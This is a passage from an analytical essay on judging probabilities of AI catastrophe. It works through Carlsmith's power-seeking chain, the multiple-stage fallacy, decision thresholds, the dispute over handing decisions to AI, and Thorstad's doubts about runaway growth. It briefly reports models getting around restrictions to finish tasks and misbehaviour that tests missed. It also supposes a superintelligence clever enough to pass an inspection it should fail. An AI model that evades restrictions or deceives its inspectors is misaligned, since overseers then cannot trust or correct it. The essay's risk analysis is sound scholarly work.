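A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different objection. If the forecasts are so unreliable, the reader asked, how can they be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk? The objection seems right, because rejecting a poorly supported estimate of 10% doesn't justify an estimate of 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case when they recommend policies that would do some good across a range of risk estimates, though the same reader replied that the range should include high ones.

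### Allowing for a faulty argument

Even a careful argument for a probability may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The overall probability of an event X is

P(X) = P(X if sound) × P(sound) + P(X if unsound) × P(unsound)

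Suppose an argument concludes that a superintelligence would be 99% likely to kill everyone. If you think the argument is 70% likely to be sound, and you would put the chance at 10% if it isn't, your overall probability is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 72%. If an equally reliable argument instead concluded that the chance was 0.1%, the same calculation would raise it to about 3%.

The correction makes extreme confidence hard to reach. Even if an argument would make the conclusion certain if sound, and you would assign the same 10% if it were unsound, you need to be about 98.9% sure that it is sound to reach 99% overall. Few philosophical arguments deserve that much confidence, and most arguments about technologies that don't exist yet don't deserve it either.

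Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with tiny probabilities, where a small chance of error can matter far more than the estimate itself. A report might put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion but have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If the chance of disaster is even one in a thousand when the report is wrong, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. For moderate estimates, a small chance of error makes little difference.

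"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible faults in an argument into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin, working before anyone knew about radioactive heating, calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test ignored reactions involving one kind of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or someone may make a mistake in the arithmetic, as hospital staff do in about 1–2% of drug doses.

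Their main example is a safety report on a particle collider. It put the chance that the collider would create a planet-destroying form of matter at less than two in a billion a year, using an argument of about 30 steps. With a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, there would be a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The argument did contain a mistake, because it relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however great the risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the report's, so a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

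The hardest number to choose is the probability that the claim is true if the argument is unsound. Changing it from 10% to 50% in the example of the 99% argument raises the overall figure from 72% to 84%. This number matters less if you can find a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If each argument is 70% likely to be sound and their faults are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 9%. But arguments about superintelligence often share premises, such as that it would have a fixed goal, and a mistake in a shared premise would make all of them unsound.

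### Multiplying along a chain

Another way to set a probability is to divide the claim into premises. Carlsmith (2021) does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for the claim that an existential catastrophe will occur by 2070. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. He gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

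| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, is highly capable, and understands what power over humans would bring it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Building such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
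| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the resulting 5% "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes make a large difference in a long chain. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave totals ranging from about 1% to 40%.

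Progress in AI can raise the total by only a limited amount, as with the tournament's extinction forecasts. Someone who thinks recent systems have shown the first two premises to be true would replace 65% and 80% with 100%, raising the total to about 10%.

Yudkowsky thinks long chains are often misleading and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky's main point, as quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that you have to estimate each stage as if you already knew that Trump had passed all the earlier ones. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, but was wrong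 to think that after passing four stages Trump would still have at best a 50% chance at each of the remaining two.

For example, suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is 50%. But a candidate who passes it is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, and the chance for each later stage rises towards 90%. The chance of passing all six stages is about 27%, compared with 1.6% if the chance were 50% at every stage.

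A second problem with chains is that people are often reluctant to say 99%. Someone who is nearly sure of each of six stages, but gives each one 90%, ends up with a total of 0.9^6, or 53%. At 99% each, the total would be 94%. A chain can also miss other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges all three problems, and says his total is a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praises the report but thinks 5% is much too low.

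Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account and there is no other route to the outcome. Carlsmith also replies that reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide how many things have to be true. Listing possibilities can also make an estimate too high. If someone lists six independent ways for a disaster to happen and gives each a modest 10%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. A useful check is to estimate the same event with a long chain, with a short one and directly, because if the answers disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

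### Detailed stories

People also make the opposite mistake. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine, and the second group gave the higher probability, even though any future with both events also includes the suspension.

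*the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses a related error, failing to multiply the probabilities along a chain of independent events. If you have a 90% chance of opening each of ten locks, your chance of opening them all is 35%, which is lower than many people would guess.

Stories about superintelligence are open to both errors. A takeover story that names the laboratory, the month and the virus may feel more convincing than the bare claim that AI might take over, and a detailed story about a wise machine ending war and disease may persuade in the same way. Such a story can show that an outcome is possible, and it may reveal a route that nobody had thought of. But each added detail can only make the whole story less likely. Carlsmith felt this about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go".

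### Paying for conclusions with assumptions

Charles Manski has a general rule for when the data run out, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. The stronger the assumptions someone needs to reach a conclusion, the less credible that conclusion is. In the election poll that he and Dominitz discuss, the single figure depends on the pollster's assumption about the people who didn't answer, so anyone who doubts that assumption can reject the figure. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for strong conclusions that researchers reach through assumptions that lack credibility.

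The same trade-off applies to minds that nobody has observed. In the table, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| Logic and present physics hold | The mind can't travel faster than light |
| It has a goal and is good at pursuing it | It will usually succeed where success is possible |
| More resources always help, and cost it nothing it cares about | It will gather resources without limit |
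| Its goal leaves no room for people, and they can't stop it | It will kill everyone |

Almost everyone accepts the first row, and fewer people accept each one after it. A hopeful version would replace the last two rows with the assumptions that moral truths exist, that the mind would discover and follow them, and that they favour human beings. Fewer people would accept each of these, too. Someone who is more confident in the last row than in the third has made the same mistake as the second group of forecasters in 1982.

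Dominitz and Manski would go further and object to many credences. They think that even a researcher who spreads probability over several assumptions is often guilty of incredible certitude, because there is commonly little credible basis for choosing the probabilities. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, so they wouldn't accept choosing the simplest one instead. They prefer to make weak assumptions and report the range that follows. This is honest, but for predictions about a superintelligence the range may be too wide to help anyone who has to make a decision.

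### How much proof a decision needs

A government deciding whether to restrict AI can't withhold judgment for lack of good evidence about superintelligence, as a scholar can, because leaving AI alone is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that officials who have to choose must often work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because there is nothing better, and compares their position to the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had no large trials to cite when they warned that seals on the booster rockets might fail in cold weather. NASA launched anyway, a seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

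How high a probability needs to be depends on the costs. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of a precaution, and r the share of the risk that the precaution removes. If we simply compare expected losses, the precaution is worth taking when

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose people can agree only that p is between 3% and 30%, and that each precaution on offer would halve the risk. If a precaution costs 1% of the loss, it is worth taking when p is above 2%, so everyone can support it without settling their dispute. If it costs 20% of the loss, it is worth taking only when p is above 40%, so nobody should support it. They have to narrow the range first only if the cost is somewhere in between, such as 5% of the loss, which makes the precaution worth taking when p is above 10%.

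Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit people's freedom. This is a reason to count the lost freedom as a large part of C, but the burden still depends on L and r. They also think that restricting AI development would probably make a catastrophe more likely. If so, r is negative, and no value of p would justify the restriction. Much of the policy argument is therefore about whether a measure would work, and a better estimate of the danger wouldn't resolve it.

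If L is large enough, this reasoning seems to let any far-fetched threat justify any precaution, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, though Narayanan and Kapoor dispute whether those probabilities mean anything. Ord and colleagues have a reply that doesn't depend on the size of the probability. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will somehow destroy the world, but it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it will, so the two possibilities cancel out. With superintelligence, the possibilities don't obviously cancel out. People can describe how building one might lead to disaster, and how delay might lead to deaths that its medicines would have prevented, and they have to compare the evidence for each.

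## Three confident claims put to the test

People can compare the evidence for a disaster and for a rescue fairly only if they hold both to the same standard. These six questions are assembled from the arguments already examined:

1. What exactly does the person claim: an action, a result, a goal, an experience or an effect on the world?
2. What ground does the claim rest on?
3. Which premise carries the most weight, and how good is the support for it?
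4. Would the same reasoning support the opposite claim?
5. What could people observe before the event that would lower confidence in the claim? (If nothing could, nothing they observe can rightly raise it either.)
6. Is the stated confidence higher than the probability of the weakest premise the claim needs? (A claim that needs several premises can't be more probable than the least probable of them.)

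Informed people now claim that a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, that it would be wise or kind enough to trust with decisions, and that we should not expect runaway superintelligence.

### It would almost certainly kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about an effect on the world. It is also conditional, because they say what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews their book and sets out its reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

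1. Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so they can't read a system's goals from its billions of numbers or write in the goals they want.
2. Training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense in which a chess engine wants to win.
3. A superintelligence will want something its trainers didn't intend, and keeping people alive won't be the best way to get it.
4. It would win a conflict with humanity.
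5. So everyone dies.

Step 1 is based on observations of present systems. The later steps are based on a general theory of agents and on analogies, especially the one with evolution. The argument depends most on step 3, whose two halves are not equally well supported. The video-game program that ran past its coin is decent evidence that a trained system can end up with an unintended goal, but poor evidence that such a goal would leave no room for people.

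Kraus's main reason for hope is that people could use AI to work out how to control stronger AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to do this by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus still finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to have useful ideas and safe enough not to kill anyone. He also doubts step 4, because other AI systems could watch a dangerous one, and billions of people and AI agents might want to stop any single mind from taking over.

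Part of the reasoning can be used against its conclusion, because if nobody can tell what a grown mind will want, nobody can tell that it will want something fatal to us. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that almost any strange goal would be easier to achieve without us. This answer again relies on instrumental convergence, which is weakest for agents with deadlines or modest aims.

Collier raises a different problem, that Yudkowsky has kept his conclusion even though people build AI in the opposite way to what he expected. In 2006 he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and he concluded that its values would change drastically as it improved itself. The book treats the fact that engineers grow AI instead as a reason to expect alien values. He and Soares could reply that superintelligence is dangerous however people build it, but then the way engineers build today's systems can't add much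 to their confidence.

The blogger Scott Alexander recommends the book, though he puts the probability of catastrophe below 25% and guesses that MIRI puts it around 95–99%. He objects to its takeover story, in which an AI called Sable becomes dangerous through a fictional technique that lets it think with many more chips at once. He writes that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump in capability is likely, this is their real disagreement with everyone else, and they should spend more time justifying it.

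A small part of that story can already be compared with events. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends, and its makers do no real safety testing. Kraus called such assumptions unrealistic in December 2025. Eleven months later Claude helped to prove the hypothesis, and by then Anthropic had tested its models extensively and published accounts of their misbehaviour. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some unreleased models could be safely released at all. This counts slightly against the story's picture of a world that heads into disaster without noticing the danger. The comparison is loose, though, because Claude needed months of expert guidance and Anthropic's tests had missed the break-ins.

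A defender of the book replies to critics that its thesis is that everyone would die, not that readers should believe this with more than 90% confidence. The defender thinks a non-expert would be mistaken to become as pessimistic as the authors after reading a single book. That is a sensible way to read a popular book, and it answers reviewers who complain that the argument falls short of proof, but it doesn't explain the authors' own confidence. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure has to allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence in the journalist's lifetime, while the book's claim assumes that someone builds one.

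MIRI published a more careful version, *The Problem*, which its staff wrote independently of the book. It has four main premises: AI progress won't stop at the human level, a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, those goals are very likely to be wrong, and building one with wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. MIRI concludes that extinction is "the expected outcome". If "very likely" means 90% and the other two premises are certain, the probability that all four hold is 81%. To reach 95%, the premises need to average almost 99% each, and to reach 99.5% they need almost 99.9%. None of the evidence supports that much confidence in the premise about wrong goals, even before allowing for a fault in the argument.

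Engineers don't know how to give a superintelligence particular goals or how to check which ones it has, and a mistake could kill everyone. Both claims are well supported, and together they make extinction a serious possibility. People who weigh step 3 differently could reasonably put the probability anywhere from a few percent to more than half.

That probability should fall if researchers learn to read a model's goals from its internal activity, and those readings correctly predict what the model does in situations unlike its training. It should rise if each new generation of models misbehaves in ways that the company's tests and published forecasts missed. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to good behaviour in weak systems. But if failures in those systems raise their confidence, a long run of successes has to lower it at least a little.

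### It could be trusted with our decisions

Gawdat's promise of salvation is the bold version of this claim. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a more careful version from Alexander. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned (roughly, that it shared the values they intended), he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". This claim is about both the AI's goals and the results it would reach.

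The usual argument for handing authority to superintelligent systems is a comparison with self-driving cars. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on November 25, 2026 that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. According to Mills, supporters of this view argue that once an AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing it control is irrational or even unethical. In the same way, they say, people should drive less once statistics show that machines drive more safely.

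Mills linked this view to remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and had described in a 2024 essay a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Two rivals had recently supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

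Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting an AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said he had mixed views on such automation. He also accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him on that point. Castro notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier in the month.

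Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Whatever Amodei privately thinks, none of the company leaders in the November dispute argued for letting AI govern.

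Some people in the dispute were making a forecast, not a recommendation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He says people share it because they think it inevitable, not because they agree it is good, and he urges them to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that every plan for avoiding a handover to machines is at least as bad as the handover, except not building superintelligence. A handover could be inevitable even if the mind that took over were neither wise nor kind.

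The comparison with cars works where people agree on what counts as success and can observe many trials. Suppose human drivers cause one death in every 100 million miles. If a fleet of self-driving cars covers 300 million miles without a death, it is probably safer, because a fleet no better than humans would manage this only about one time in twenty. Nobody can run a civilisation hundreds of times under an AI and count the failures, and people don't agree on what would count as a failure. A good record at driving or medicine is also weak evidence of how well an AI would govern, because a ruler has chances to gain power that a driver never has.

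The claim therefore depends almost entirely on the words "satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned". Teslo asks how anyone could determine this, and at present nobody can. The mind's great ability is also an equally good reason to expect a bad outcome if its aims are bad, as with the driver who secretly wants his passenger to miss the flight. A mind clever enough to govern well would also be clever enough to pass an inspection it should fail.

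Alexander's confidence is reasonable because he keeps the condition. Someone who drops it and says that a superintelligence would be trustworthy can't reasonably be more confident of that than they are that engineers can give it the right goals. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that engineers can do this, and there is too little evidence to be nearly certain either way.

Trust in AI for particular tasks has better support, and it can be as strong as the record of checked results if conditions stay similar. Confidence in anything broader should fall when models get around restrictions to finish a task, as Claude did in the cases Anthropic published in October. That confidence should rise if AI advice on public policy keeps producing the effects the AI predicted and researchers can confirm that the model wasn't hiding other aims.

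Some objections would remain even then, because they are objections to being ruled at all, however wise the ruler is. Amodei compares government by AI to autocracy and argues that faster decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have consented to it.

### Runaway growth is not to be expected

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that the mind in these arguments will arrive in the way people imagine. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He denies that there is good reason to expect self-improving AI to keep getting smarter at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond us. This is a claim about how capable AI will become, and it rests mainly on a reference class of other growth processes. He gives five reasons:

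- *The claim is extraordinary.* It starts with a low probability, so it needs strong evidence.
- *Good ideas get harder to find.* In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s it produced less than one.
- *One bottleneck is enough to slow growth.* If nine-tenths of a computation can be made as fast as you like and the rest can't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
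- *Physics and resources set limits.* Some transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- *More computing power buys less and less intelligence.* Exponential increases in computing have brought only steady, linear gains in chess and Go ratings. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

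He also warns against making predictions by extending a curve. A famous model from 1960 fitted the growth of the world's population well but predicted that it would become infinite in 2026, when the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad then examines the main arguments on the other side. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the formula

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of improving further

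Suppose an AI becomes twice as intelligent and can therefore put in twice the effort. If further improvement is as difficult as before, progress doubles in speed, which gives exponential growth. If it is half as difficult, progress becomes four times as fast, and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. If it is twice as difficult, the speed stays the same and growth is linear.

Bostrom derives an intelligence explosion by assuming that the difficulty halves. To support this, he imagines that computer capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he says fits the historical record. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. By 2014, chip makers needed about eighteen times as much research for each doubling as they did in 1971. The philosopher David Chalmers argues instead that a more intelligent designer builds a proportionately more intelligent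 machine, and notes that Alan Turing designed much more than an average person could. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available.

These are strong criticisms of the arguments for an explosion, but some of Thorstad's evidence depends on the choice of scale. Under the Elo formula, if a player's chess rating rises in a straight line, their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad could fairly reply that people who predict an explosion should say which scale matters for designing AI.

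The limits Thorstad describes also allow very fast change. Research that runs ten times faster does a decade's work in a year. Thorstad notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He considers that too slow for an explosion, though most people would still find it alarming. MIRI adds that nothing should hold AI at the human level for long, because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting more chips.

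The evidence from 2026 counts somewhat against Thorstad's side. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September and speeds up the development of the next model, according to The Straits Times. AI has also solved hundreds of research problems in mathematics, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms, which AI can help to find. But the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster research is going. If writing code took half of a researcher's time, doing it instantly would at most double the researcher's speed. Confirming an explosion would require evidence that each improvement makes the next one easier, which none of these figures measures.

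Past growth can also support the opposite conclusion. Growth has often slowed, but on Hanson's figures it also sped up enormously with farming and again with industry. Thorstad is right that a single bottleneck can slow growth, but nobody can tell from his five reasons whether the slowdown will come before or after AI has far surpassed us. Anyone reassured by his argument has to assume it will come before, and that is the weakest premise. He writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but he doesn't show this. Bad arguments for an explosion don't make an explosion improbable, so he has to rely on the low probability he started with.

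Thorstad makes a strong case against the assumption that AI will leap to superintelligence within days, but his case is weak against the expectation that AI will surpass people in nearly everything over some years. He also says that if superintelligence arrived more slowly, other groups would have more time to compete with the leading AI, people would have more time to learn, and anyone predicting extinction would have to explain how a less godlike system could cause it.

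Economists could test his main premise by tracking how much AI improves for a given amount of research effort and computing power. If that improvement grew over several generations of AI-run research, confidence in his view should fall sharply. If it kept shrinking even with AI doing most of the research, his view would look much more plausible.

### Where the two sides part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI to find out which kinds of premise divide people who argue about AI risk. They extracted each guest's conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. Two language models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and filled in premises the speaker had left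 unstated. Two people checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. They then looked for root disagreements, which wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement. The table compares the share of each kind of root disagreement with the share expected from how often the speakers used that kind of premise.

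| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the rest. So the two sides mostly accept the same facts and agree that extinction would be terrible, but disagree about what will happen and what causes what. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, which is step 3 of the case for extinction. A leading optimistic argument was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which is close to Thorstad's view.

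*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in experts' statements. Some experts expect whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate the world, and others expect it to escape control and destroy or disempower humanity. Both groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether its builders could control it. A third group expects AI to take over much human work without transforming the world so completely.

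The thousands of pairs behind the podcast figures come from only 193 conclusions, all by guests of one interviewer, and what people say in an interview may not be what convinced them. The results also may not apply to the dispute about handing decisions to AI, where values probably matter more, since Amodei's objection to autocracy is neither a forecast nor a causal claim.

Evidence could help resolve only part of the disagreement between two of the guests. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people are overstating the catastrophic risks, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technology still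 applies when there is no second chance. People can observe how gradually AI improves and test whether some systems catch others that misbehave, but they can't safely test whether humanity would recover from losing control of a superintelligence.
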